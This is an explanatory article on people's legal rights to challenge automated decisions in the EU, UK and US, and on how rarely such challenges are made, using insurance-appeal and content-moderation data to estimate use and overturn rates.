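# Why people rarely challenge automated decisions, and who helps them do it

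## What rights do people have to challenge an automated decision?

Banks, insurers, employers, online platforms and government departments use software to make or prepare decisions about people. An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes wholly or with little human judgement. It is an adverse decision if it leaves that person worse off, through a refusal, cut, removal, suspension or penalty. Under the laws of many countries, the affected person (the person the decision is about) may be able to learn about the decision, get an explanation, correct the data behind it, ask a human to reconsider, and go to a regulator or a court.

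Some of these rights date from the era of paper files and apply to any refusal, whether a person or software made it. Others apply only when software decided alone, a narrow and much-disputed category. None of them is enough by itself to provide contestability, the practical ability to challenge a decision and have it changed if it is wrong. A person can have all of these rights and still fail to get a wrong decision changed because one step in the process has no deadline or leads to the wrong organisation.

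Irena, a hypothetical customer, applies for a 4,000-euro loan on a bank's website. The bank requests a score from a credit agency, the score falls below the bank's threshold, and the website turns her down within seconds. No employee looks at the application, so the decision is wholly automated. The agency's file on her includes an unpaid debt that belongs to someone else with the same name.

### One refusal in the European Union

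Irena first has to find out that software refused her. Articles 13 and 14 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, require a controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, to disclose automated decision-making. This duty is tied to the collection of the data, so the disclosure usually appears in a privacy notice that Irena clicked past before she applied. The GDPR does not require the refusal message itself to mention software. For consumer loans, national laws implementing the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive are due to apply from 20 November 2026. When a lender rejects an application based on automated processing, these laws must require it to tell the applicant that the processing was automated and that she can ask for a human assessment. The directive does not cover people whom software turns down for a flat or a phone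 contract.

The stronger protections come from Article 22, which gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It has three wide exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A lender that relies on contract or consent must offer at least human intervention, a chance for the applicant to give her view, and a way to contest the decision. Because of the word "solely", Article 22 and its safeguards do not apply if a bank employee really weighs Irena's application, with the score as one item among several. She can still see and correct her data.

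For years it was also unclear whether a credit refusal was the credit agency's decision or the bank's. The agency could say that it only supplied a score, and the bank could say that it didn't know how the score was calculated. The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed this question in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. OQ, as the judgment calls her, had failed to get a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sent the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and asked it to erase entries that she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets and said that its customers made the decisions. She complained to the data protection authority of Hesse in October 2018, and it rejected her complaint in June 2020.

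The Court held that calculating the score is itself the decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases where a consumer's score is too low. The Court also worried that, under a narrower reading, the agency would owe no explanation because it had not decided anything, and the bank could not give one because it generally lacks the information.

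In a less noticed passage that may matter more, the Court described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which an organisation can breach even if no affected person invokes it. A regulator can therefore act against a scoring agency without waiting for an applicant to complain. The ruling is weaker when the facts are disputed. An agency can argue that a particular lender mixes the score with other information, and an applicant cannot check whether that is true. As Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) pointed out, the case was the Court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22, and by then the GDPR had applied for five and a half years.

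Irena can put her questions to the agency, because Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disagreed about whether that meant an explanation of her own result or just a general description of the system. In 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that it was a genuine right to an explanation. A mobile operator had refused the applicant, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy. But the information the agency then gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

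The Court required the agency to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles that it actually applied to her data. Neither an algorithm nor a detailed account of every step of the calculation meets that standard. The Court indicated that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. For Irena, that could be a single sentence saying that her score would have cleared the bank's threshold without the unpaid debt on her file. She would spot the mistake at once from that sentence, but not from the kind of answer CK received, which was that the agency had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight.

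Companies also can no longer withhold information just by claiming that it is a trade secret. A company that makes this claim must give the material to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. The Court ruled out an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret.

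An explanation of this kind may not help someone who wants the decision changed. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which uses credit scoring as its example, finds existing methods of generating explanations inadequate and argues for reading "explanation" broadly. That seems right in Irena's case, because someone can know why a score was low without knowing whether that was an acceptable reason to refuse.

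CK spent more than five years trying to enforce a decision in her favour, in a dispute over a contract worth 120 euros a year. An Austrian court made that decision in October 2019, but the agency supplied nothing further. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, declined to do so, and she had to sue again. The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 and left the Vienna court to apply the ruling.

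Correcting the data is simpler. Article 16 obliges the agency to correct inaccurate data without undue delay, and the agency normally has one month to respond to a request, with two more if the request is complex. Irena does not need Article 22 for this, and her general right to a copy of her data applies whether or not software decided alone. But Article 16 covers only the data. The agency should pass the correction on to those who received the wrong entry, but nobody then has to reopen the refused loan. The article also helps little with a complaint about the prediction itself because, unlike "That is not my debt," "I am a better risk than you think" is very hard to frame as a claim of inaccuracy.

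To reopen the refusal, Irena needs the human intervention that Article 22 provides for, which is an internal review by the organisation that made the decision. European regulators' guidelines call for a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the outcome, but the article does not specify how thorough the review must be or whether the reviewer may rely on the same score. The SCHUFA ruling complicates this because, if the score is the decision, the duty to provide a human reviewer falls on the agency, which does not lend money. The Court did not settle whether the bank's refusal is also an automated decision, so a careful adviser would have her write to both the agency and the bank. The Consumer Credit Directive is more practical. It entitles her to have the creditor review both the assessment and the lending decision, and the assessment need only involve automated processing for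 this right to apply.

In an external review, a body independent of the decision-maker, such as a tribunal or dispute body, reconsiders the decision. Irena can complain to her data protection authority, which can order the agency to explain her score or correct her file. If the authority rejects her complaint, she can go to court. The Court of Justice of the European Union requires full judicial review in such cases, and rejected SCHUFA's argument that the court should check only whether the authority had handled the complaint properly. Irena can also sue the bank or the agency directly and claim compensation if she can prove damage. The GDPR never asks a regulator or judge to decide whether she should have the loan. The bank may lawfully refuse her again if it works from a corrected file, explains the score and has an employee reconsider.

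### The AI Act, and when its right to an explanation starts

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds a right to an explanation that is not limited to "solely" automated decisions, so it can apply even if a bank employee signed the loan refusal. Article 86 covers decisions that a deployer, the organisation using an AI system, bases on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act. The list includes systems that assess creditworthiness and systems used in hiring, education, policing and migration. Systems for critical infrastructure are also on the list, but Article 86 excludes them. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

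Article 86 covers the partly automated cases that the GDPR misses, but it offers only an explanation, not a correction, review or fresh decision. It also doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right, so Irena would still rely on the GDPR for a wholly automated refusal. According to an analysis published by the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc, Article 86 is likely to have limited practical impact for this reason, and because it applies only to high-risk systems.

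It is not straightforward to say whether Irena can use Article 86 today, but on the plain text it already applies. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 concerns only Annex III, so the 2028 date is irrelevant to it. The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the European Commission's online version of the text after the omnibus, shows no amendment to it. The law firm note A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the general rule that provisions apply from 2 August 2026 if they were not already in force and the omnibus did not postpone them.

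*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) nevertheless says the right takes practical effect in December 2027, and there is a decent argument for that date. The omnibus postponed Section 1 of Chapter III, which contains the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, so a bank that received Irena's request today could reply that no high-risk system legally exists yet. The right probably does formally apply already, but nobody should count on enforcing it before December 2027. Several member states had also yet to appoint authorities to supervise certain AI systems, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

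A transitional rule could matter more than either date, because the amended Article 111 exempts operators of high-risk systems that were already on the market before the high-risk rules start, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. Deployers count as operators under the Act, so a scoring system that goes on sale in 2026 and keeps its design might never come under Article 86, at least when a private organisation uses it. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

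The July regulation amends the AI Act and the rules on aviation and machinery, but leaves Article 22 of the GDPR unchanged. In November 2025, alongside its proposal for that regulation, the Commission published a second draft that would amend the GDPR. The Commission's draft would recast Article 22 as a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed, and would let a lender rely on the contract exception even where a human could have taken the decision. The European Parliament was still considering the draft in mid-August 2026, according to Kowalski's *AI Act* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a note by the consultancy usd, forecasts agreement in the first half of 2027.

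### The United Kingdom since February 2026

If Irena lives in Leeds, a different rule applies. The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. Article 22 prohibited significant decisions made by software alone, with exceptions, whereas the new articles allow them on almost any lawful ground for using the data, provided the controller has safeguards in place. Article 22B keeps tighter restrictions on decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health, ethnicity or religion.

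Article 22A treats a decision as solely automated when it involves no meaningful human involvement, so the rules should still apply to a lender whose employee just clicks "confirm" on a queue of refusals. How much involvement counts as meaningful is not settled. Controllers must consider how far profiling produced the decision, and Article 22D lets the government settle particular cases by regulation. Under Article 22C, the controller must give the person information about the decision, let her make representations, provide human intervention if she requests it, and let her contest the outcome. Because the information must be about decisions already taken about her, it is closer to a proper notice of refusal than the general disclosures in the EU's Articles 13 and 14 are.

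At later stages of a challenge, her position is weaker than in the EU. British courts may take account of the SCHUFA ruling but need not follow it, so a credit agency can still argue that its score is not a decision. She can complain to the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator. If the regulator sides with the lender, the tribunal cannot overrule it on the merits. The tribunal can only order the regulator to handle the complaint and report progress. To get a ruling on whether the lender broke the law, she would normally have to sue.

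### Credit and insurance in the United States

American federal law has no counterpart to Article 22, which is partly an advantage for a refused borrower because she doesn't have to prove that software acted alone. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender has 30 days from a completed application to tell Irena its decision. If it refuses her, it must give the specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The regulation expressly treats "you did not reach a qualifying score" as an insufficient reason. If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to name the agency that supplied the report and disclose any score it used, along with the main factors that lowered the score. The lender must also tell her that she can get a free copy of the report within 60 days and dispute its contents.

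She can then dispute the stranger's debt. The agency must investigate free of charge, generally within 30 days, and correct or delete any entry it finds inaccurate or cannot verify. No general federal rule requires the lender to have a person review its decision, even after the file is corrected, so in practice she reapplies. Both statutes allow private lawsuits, but only for breaches of their rules or for discrimination, so she has no claim if the lender honestly misjudged her risk.

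Under the Affordable Care Act and related rules, a patient in most private US health plans has 180 days to appeal a denied claim to the insurer, and the person who denied the claim may not decide the appeal. If the insurer refuses again and the dispute involves medical judgement, the patient has four months to request external review by an independent reviewer, whose decision binds the insurer. The reviewer can therefore replace the insurer's decision, which no regulator in Irena's European case can do. These rights apply to a denial whether staff, software or both produced it, so figures on insurance appeals seldom show how automated the original decisions were.

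Colorado's AI Act of 2024 tried to go further. It covered decisions about lending, insurance, housing, jobs and other important matters in which an AI system was a substantial factor. People would get notice beforehand, a statement of reasons after an adverse decision, a chance to correct personal data, and an appeal with human review where technically feasible. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the Act. The legislature then delayed its start from 1 February to 30 June 2026, and by the spring of 2026 a narrower replacement was under consideration. Much commentary still describes the 2024 text, which is therefore a poor guide to what Coloradans can demand now.

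### Who helps, and how to count the results

Hardly anyone could do all this alone. An intermediary is a person or body, other than the affected person and the decision-maker, that helps to notice, understand, bring or resolve a challenge. Intermediaries differ in whom they answer to and what they can force others to do.

Advisers and representatives can help Irena only if she goes to them. An adviser, such as a debt charity or a citizens' advice office, could tell her that her refusal was automated and help her draft the requests to the agency and the bank, but she would still send them herself. A representative, such as a lawyer, or a union officer at a hearing, acts in her name and can argue with the other side and keep track of the deadlines.

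Organisations that act for a group depend much less on that. A campaign organisation can pool many people's requests or fund a test case, a lawsuit that is about one or a few people but is chosen because its result will apply to many others. GDPR Article 80 allows non-profit bodies to represent people, and the Platform Work Directive adds rights for people who work through apps. Since 27 July 2026, consumer organisations have also been able to bring collective actions under the AI Act, as A&O Shearman notes.

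Regulators, tribunals and ombudsmen investigate or adjudicate, so they cannot take Irena's side at the outset. An ombudsman is an independent official who investigates complaints about an organisation and usually can recommend a remedy but not order one. The EU's certified out-of-court bodies for disputes with online platforms are also in this group. One organisation can fill several of these roles, as a union does when it both advises a member and runs a test case.

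Two rates measure how such a system performs. The use rate is the share of adverse decisions that people challenge. The overturn rate is the share of challenged decisions that are changed, wholly or partly, in the challenger's favour. Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 applicants in a year, 100 challenge the refusal at internal review and 40 succeed. The use rate is 1% and the overturn rate is 40%. Multiplying the two gives the share of all refusals that the challenges changed, 0.4%. Each stage of challenge has its own rates. If 6 of the 60 people who lose at internal review go on to a tribunal, the tribunal's use rate is 10% of the refusals upheld at internal review, but only 0.06% of all the lender's refusals.

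## How often do people use these rights?

Measuring how often people challenge adverse decisions requires a count of both the decisions and the challenges. American health insurers have to report both for some of their plans, so the most reliable figures come from them. Similar figures don't seem to exist for loans like Irena's.

### American health insurance

HealthCare.gov is the federal website where people in many states buy private health plans under the Affordable Care Act. The health policy organisation KFF, in *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), counted about 85 million denials among the 451 million claims that insurers selling plans on the site received from in-network doctors and hospitals. Patients appealed at least 262,982 of these denials to the insurer, which is 0.31%, or about one in 320. The count is a minimum because the federal agency that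 publishes the data withholds any count below ten, but with 157 insurers reporting, the missing appeals cannot total much more than 1,400.

Insurers upheld 165,863 of these denials. KFF reports this as 66% of appeals, but its counts give 63%, so insurers overturned between 34% and 37% of the denials they reviewed internally. Internal review therefore changed roughly 0.1% of all denials. At least 5,881 claims went on to external review, which KFF puts at 4% of the denials that insurers had upheld. That is about seven in 100,000 of all 85 million denials. KFF could not calculate how often those patients won because too many of the external review counts are withheld.

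The 85 million denials were of bills for treatment that patients had already received, and many probably left nobody worse off. Administrative problems such as duplicates and missing information made up 25% of the reasons insurers gave, and an unexplained "other" made up 36%. If a hospital files a new claim instead of resubmitting the old one, the old one still counts as denied even when the insurer pays the new one. Only 5% of the reasons concerned medical necessity, where patients have the most to argue about. Even if 5% of the denials were of that kind and every appeal was about one of them, only about 6% of them would have been appealed.

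Surveys count people instead of claims, and give a higher figure. In KFF's 2023 consumer survey, one in ten insured adults who had a problem with their insurance in the past year had filed a formal appeal. The problem didn't have to be a denial, so this isn't a use rate either. The survey figure is probably the better guide to what people do once they notice a problem, and the 0.31% to how many of an insurer's denials anyone contests.

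Patients in Medicare Advantage challenge refusals far more often. These private plans provide Medicare, the federal insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over, and nearly all require prior authorisation, the insurer's approval before certain kinds of care. In 2024 the insurers decided 52.8 million requests and refused 4.1 million wholly or partly, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least partly. Appeals therefore changed about 9% of the refusals, compared with 0.1% on HealthCare.gov.

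Part of the gap comes from what each dataset counts. A refused authorisation stops care that a doctor has just requested and the patient has not yet received, and the doctor can file the appeal. The 11.5% appeal rate therefore includes appeals by both patients and doctors, and the figures don't separate them.

The rate has also changed since 2019, when it was 7.5%, and it varies widely between companies. Patients and doctors appealed 1.6% of refusals at Kaiser, which is unusual in running its own hospitals, and 19.9% at CVS Health. The same federal appeal rules cover both companies, so the rules cannot explain the twelvefold difference. In traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself and which requires authorisation for only a few services, 6.4% of about 72,000 refusals in 2022 led to an appeal, and 28.7% of appeals succeeded. The rate there also varied widely by service. It was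 19.6% for non-emergency ambulance transport and 1.5% for certain medical equipment.

In Medicare Advantage, if the insurer upholds its refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent external reviewer. HealthCare.gov patients have to request external review, which explains the 4% figure.

New figures for 2025 show how often insurers overturned refusals on appeal, but not how often people appealed. A federal rule required insurers to publish figures on their authorisation decisions by the end of March 2026, and KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected them from the largest companies. Insurers refused 12% of standard, non-urgent requests in Medicare Advantage, 14% in Medicaid managed care (private plans for people on low incomes) and 18% on HealthCare.gov. They overturned 67%, 47% and 43% of the refusals that were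 appealed. The rule requires only percentages and lets insurers choose whether to publish the number of appeals, so a reported overturn rate of 0% can mean that an insurer rejected every appeal or received none.

The 2025 figure of 67% for Medicare Advantage covers only standard requests at six large insurers, and KFF weighted it by enrolment. The drop from 80.7% is therefore not good evidence that appeals have become harder to win.

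These figures don't show how automated the denials were. Insurers do use AI to review authorisation requests, though, and KFF thinks this partly explains why they now typically answer in about a day.

### Data rights in Europe

Counts of how often people use their GDPR rights aren't available, so the evidence has to come from surveys. In March 2019, ten months after the regulation began to apply, Eurobarometer, the EU's series of opinion polls, asked 27,524 people about six of these rights. According to the European Commission's report, *The General Data Protection Regulation* (2019), 41% had heard of "the right to have a say when decisions are automated", which the question illustrated with an algorithm deciding on a loan. Only 8% said they had used it, the lowest share for any of the six rights, while 24% said they had objected to direct marketing, 18% had asked to see their data, and 16%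 had corrected their data or tried to.

The 8% figure is best read as an upper limit on how many people had invoked Article 22 by the time of the survey. It is hard to believe as a measure of formal challenges, because it would mean that tens of millions of people had used a right so rarely litigated that the Court of Justice first interpreted it in 2023. A respondent who had once asked a bank clerk to reconsider a refusal could truthfully have answered yes. The 8% is also a share of the whole sample, including people who had never been turned down by software, so it can't be compared with the insurance figures as a rate of use.

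British surveys produce a much larger number that means less. In the ICO's *Findings from the Public Attitudes on Information Rights Survey, 2024* (2024), the Information Commissioner's Office reports that 76% of 5,533 online adults had exercised at least one information right. Respondents qualified by having ever done any one of eight things:

| Action | Share who had done it |
|---|---|
| Asked an organisation to stop sending electronic marketing | 66% |
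| Refused to provide biometric data | 30% |
| Asked for personal data to be deleted | 28% |
| Asked for limits on how an organisation uses the data | 26% |
| Asked an organisation to stop using the data altogether | 24% |
| Asked to see a privacy policy | 22% |
| Asked for a copy of their data | 20% |
| Made a freedom of information request | 16% |

Most of the 76% must therefore have unsubscribed from marketing emails or texts. The ICO describes the use of rights other than unsubscribing as low. None of the eight actions is a challenge to an automated decision or a request to correct wrong data, and Irena needs the correction first. The closest is requesting a copy of one's data, which 20% had done, but people do that for many reasons.

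The sample also leaves out people who are rarely online. In telephone interviews with 500 adults who had little or no digital experience, 43% said they had exercised a right. The ICO's *Public Attitudes on Information Rights Survey 2025* (2025) again found that 76% had done so in a larger online sample of 8,019. MLex's *Trust in organizations' use of personal data declines, UK privacy regulator says* (2026) reports that in the 2026 survey, of more than 7,800 adults, awareness of information rights and satisfaction with how organisations answer requests had both risen.

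### Hiring software in New York City

New York City has a law specifically about automated decisions, but it has drawn almost no complaints. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that an employer must have the tool independently audited for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates before using it.

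New York City's consumer and worker protection department had received no complaints under Local Law 144 by September 2024, a spokesperson told Columbia News Service for *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) and *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, both compliance guides, report two complaints in that period.

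The department received two complaints, but people may have tried to make more. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline posing as complainants, 75% of their calls never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that most of the test calls were not recorded as complaints about hiring tools. The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including clearer filing instructions and better tracking, but declined to research why there were so few complaints.

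Nobody knows how many applicants such software screened in those two years, so the share who complained can't be calculated. A complaint under this law also differs from an insurance appeal. It alleges that an employer skipped the audit or the notice, and even if the city agrees, the applicant doesn't get the rejection reconsidered.

### Content moderation in the EU

The big exception is content moderation, where people challenge millions of decisions. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires platforms to let users contest a removed post, a suspended account or a delisted product through a free internal complaint. In the first two years, users appealed 165 million decisions and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). These are also the most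 clearly automated decisions for which there are figures. *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) analysed 439 million decisions by eight very large platforms and found that software enforced the vast majority.

As a share of moderation decisions, though, the 165 million appeals look much more ordinary. Platforms must submit a statement of reasons for each decision to a public EU database. There is no total for the same two years, but there are totals for shorter periods. The European Commission's counter has shown 3.7 billion statements in 180 days, and kamanda's *The Hidden Patterns in 10 Billion Content Moderation Decisions* reports more than 10 billion from 154 platforms in another six-month period. If users spread their appeals evenly over the two years, they made about 41 million every six months, which is 1.1% of the smaller total or 0.4% of the larger.

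A better count of appeals exists for the second half of 2025, the first period for which all platforms had to report in the same format. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the very large platforms' reports and finds 45.3 million complaints with a known outcome. The platforms wholly or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of these cases. Dividing the 45.3 million complaints by the same two totals as before gives a use rate of 1.2% or about 0.45%. Google Search reported another 17.8 million complaints without disclosing any outcomes. Including them would raise the higher estimate to 1.7%.

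These are order-of-magnitude estimates. The periods do not match, and the European Commission acknowledges that platforms' reports before July 2025 varied widely in format and covered different dates. Some complaints may also concern decisions that have no statement of reasons, because users can complain when a platform leaves up a post they reported, and platforms don't issue a statement for those decisions. Still, a use rate near the 11.5% in Medicare Advantage would require hundreds of millions of complaints every six months, several times more than platforms have reported.

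An appeal button inside an app seems to produce more challenges per decision than the HealthCare.gov process, perhaps one and a half to five times as many. Challenges are still uncommon, and their total number is huge mainly because there are so many decisions.

Complainants probably include sellers as well as private individuals whose posts were removed. Google Shopping handled 2.3 million complaints and reversed its decision in 90.3% of them, and the retailer SHEIN reversed 93.5%. Maynard links the high rates on marketplaces to disputes about removed products, where the challenger is often likely to be a seller with income at stake. TikTok reversed 46.2% and YouTube 9.6%. YouTube also imposed about 1.5 million of the platforms' 1.65 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints". Outside dispute bodies received about one case for every 3,000 complaints that the platforms decided.

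### The sectors compared

"Share changed" in the table is the share of all adverse decisions that challenges changed, where both rates are known.

| Decisions | How automated | Adverse decisions | Use rate | Overturn rate | Share changed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthCare.gov claims, internal review, 2024 | Not recorded | About 85 million | At least 0.31% | 34–37% | About 0.1% | KFF |
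| HealthCare.gov claims, external review, 2024 | Not recorded | 165,863 upheld denials | About 4% | Unknown | Unknown | KFF |
| Medicare Advantage authorisations, 2024 | Not recorded; some use of AI | 4.1 million | 11.5% | 80.7% | About 9% | KFF |
| Traditional Medicare authorisations, 2022 | Not recorded | About 72,000 | 6.4% | 28.7% | About 2% | KFF |
| EU content moderation, six months | Mostly automated | 3.7 to over 10 billion | Roughly 0.4–1.7% | 39.1% | Roughly 0.2–0.5% | Maynard; European Commission |
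| New York City hiring tools, two years | Wholly or partly | Unknown | Unknown; two complaints | Unknown | Unknown | RiskTemplate |

Use rates range from below 1% to just over 11%, and the highest is in the sector where a doctor can bring the challenge. The rates don't support a much finer ranking of the sectors, because a denied duplicate bill, a refused course of chemotherapy and a deleted comment each count as one adverse decision. A high overturn rate also doesn't prove that the unchallenged decisions were equally bad, since the people who appeal may have stronger cases.

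### Where nobody counts

Even in American health insurance, the published figures cover a minority of privately insured people. The Affordable Care Act requires most private plans, including employer plans, to report denials, but the federal government has so far applied the requirement only to plans on HealthCare.gov. State reporting laws don't apply to plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most insured Americans under 65. State insurance regulators collect data on appeals through their national association, which shares the full results with them but not with the public.

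Data on credit decisions are even more limited. Regulation B doesn't require American lenders to publish how many rejected applicants dispute the decision. The GDPR likewise doesn't require companies to publish how many people request human intervention under Article 22, or how many of them get a different decision. Regulators learn only about the people who go on to complain to them.

In Britain even the number of automated decisions is unknown. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a government survey in which 1% of businesses that handle digital personal data, and 10% of the large ones, reported using automated decision-making in 2024. The survey figures don't show how many decisions each business made, and one large bank can refuse more people in a week than thousands of small firms do in a year. Many organisations also class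 their systems as "decision support" because an employee is involved, so those systems aren't counted even if the employee does very little.

By November 2025, a British government register described more than 100 algorithmic tools used in the public sector, including some that score the risk of fraud in Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, and others that select taxpayers for investigation. Most of these tools probably influence an official's decision rather than making it alone. The register does not record how many people the tools affect or how many challenges those people bring.

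## What does low use prove?

Critics of automated systems often note that few people appeal and that a high share of appeals succeed, then conclude that most of the unchallenged decisions must be wrong too. The estate of Gene Lokken and seven other plaintiffs make this argument in their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) against the American insurer UnitedHealth. They accuse the company of cutting off elderly patients' care on the basis of nH Predict, software that estimates how much nursing or rehabilitation a patient will need after a hospital stay. They allege that UnitedHealth knows the software has a "90% error rate" and keeps using it because only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal.

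The plaintiffs believe that insurers or judges reverse 90% of the denials that patients appeal. The 0.2% appeal rate comes from a KFF study of Affordable Care Act plans, but the plaintiffs had Medicare Advantage plans, whose members appeal much more often. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies both allegations. The court had not certified a class when the company filed the answer in September. The two sides also disagree about how automated the decisions were. The plaintiffs allege that employees had to keep nursing home stays within 1% of the software's projection. According to The Hospitalist, naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that developed nH Predict, said the model was not used to make coverage decisions.

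Even if both of the plaintiffs' numbers were right, the software's error rate could be almost anything.

### What appeal figures can show

If we assume for now that every reversal corrects an error and every upheld decision was right, then wrong decisions that people challenged make up *a* × *r* of all adverse decisions, where *a* is the use rate and *r* is the overturn rate. Nobody has tested the unchallenged share, 1 − *a*. The overall error rate is *a* × *r* if all of those unchallenged decisions were right, and *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) if all of them were wrong. With the plaintiffs' figures, the error rate is between 0.18% and 99.98%.

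The table applies the same calculation to KFF's figures for 2024 and to figures on three kinds of care after a hospital stay. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) reports the second set, which comes from HHS OIG, the inspector general's office at the US health department. None of these sources records how automated the decisions were.

| Denials | Use rate | Overturn rate | Lowest possible error rate | Highest possible error rate |
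|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthCare.gov claims | 0.31% | 34–37% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| Medicare Advantage, all authorisations | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 97.8% |
| Medicare Advantage, skilled nursing facilities | 18% | 95% | 17.1% | 99.1% |
| Medicare Advantage, inpatient rehabilitation | 31% | 43% | 13.3% | 82.3% |
| Medicare Advantage, long-term care hospitals | 36% | 36% | 13.0% | 77.0% |

The gap between the two ends of the range is always 1 − *a*, so only a higher appeal rate can narrow it. A higher overturn rate moves both ends up equally. The 95% overturn rate for skilled nursing facilities leaves more uncertainty than the 36% rate for long-term care hospitals, because a smaller share of the decisions was appealed.

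Anyone who concludes from these ranges that most denials are wrong is assuming that unchallenged decisions are wrong as often as challenged ones. That would be reasonable if people appealed at random. Take 1,000 Medicare Advantage denials, of which patients or doctors appeal 115 and win 93. If the other 885 are wrong at the same rate, about 807 of the 1,000 are wrong. If only 100 of the 885 are wrong, the total is 193, but the appeal figures are the same. For that to happen, people would only have to appeal about half of the wrong denials and 3% of the right ones, which is plausible when a doctor who knows the coverage rules decides which cases are worth the paperwork.

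Some of the figures fit this kind of selection. In traditional Medicare in 2022, patients and providers appealed 1.5% of denials for certain medical equipment and won 63.9% of those appeals, but they appealed 19.6% of ambulance denials and won 26.3%. The three rows for care after a hospital stay show the same pattern. Kaiser doesn't fit, since it had the lowest appeal rate and the lowest overturn rate of the large Medicare Advantage insurers. Selection could also work in the opposite direction if the people with the strongest cases are too ill to appeal.

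A reversal also doesn't always mean that the first decision was wrong. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked documents that the doctor supplied with the appeal. KFF also suggests that an insurer expecting few appeals might prefer to concede them rather than risk losing at Medicare Advantage's automatic external review, which would harm the plan's star rating, the federal quality score. This could partly explain the 95% at skilled nursing facilities, but insurers face the same penalty over rehabilitation and long-term hospital care, where they concede less than half as often. Conceding those stays is more expensive, though.

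The true error rate could be below the range if some reversals did not correct errors, or above it if reviewers upheld some bad decisions.

HHS OIG drew a more careful conclusion than the plaintiffs did. Its *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers requests for skilled nursing facilities at 19 insurers in June 2024 and finds that the insurers reversed 97% of the appealed denials that naviHealth had issued. According to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*, UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its own appealed denials. HHS OIG concluded that "some" patients had initially been refused necessary care and that the unappealed denials were a concern. The appeal data support that conclusion, but finding out how many of the unappealed denials were wrong would require reviewing the case files.

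### An audit of Medicare Advantage denials

HHS OIG had already done this for an earlier set of denials in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). Auditors listed every denial that 15 of the largest insurers had issued in the first week of June 2019. They then drew a random sample of 250 denied authorisations and 250 denied payments, regardless of whether anyone had appealed. After removing ineligible cases, they had 247 authorisations and 183 payments left.

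Specialists in medical coding and billing checked each file against Medicare's coverage rules, and doctors examined the cases that depended on medical need. One doctor could decide a case in the insurer's favour, but a panel of three had to agree before a refused service counted as medically necessary, so the method slightly favoured the insurers.

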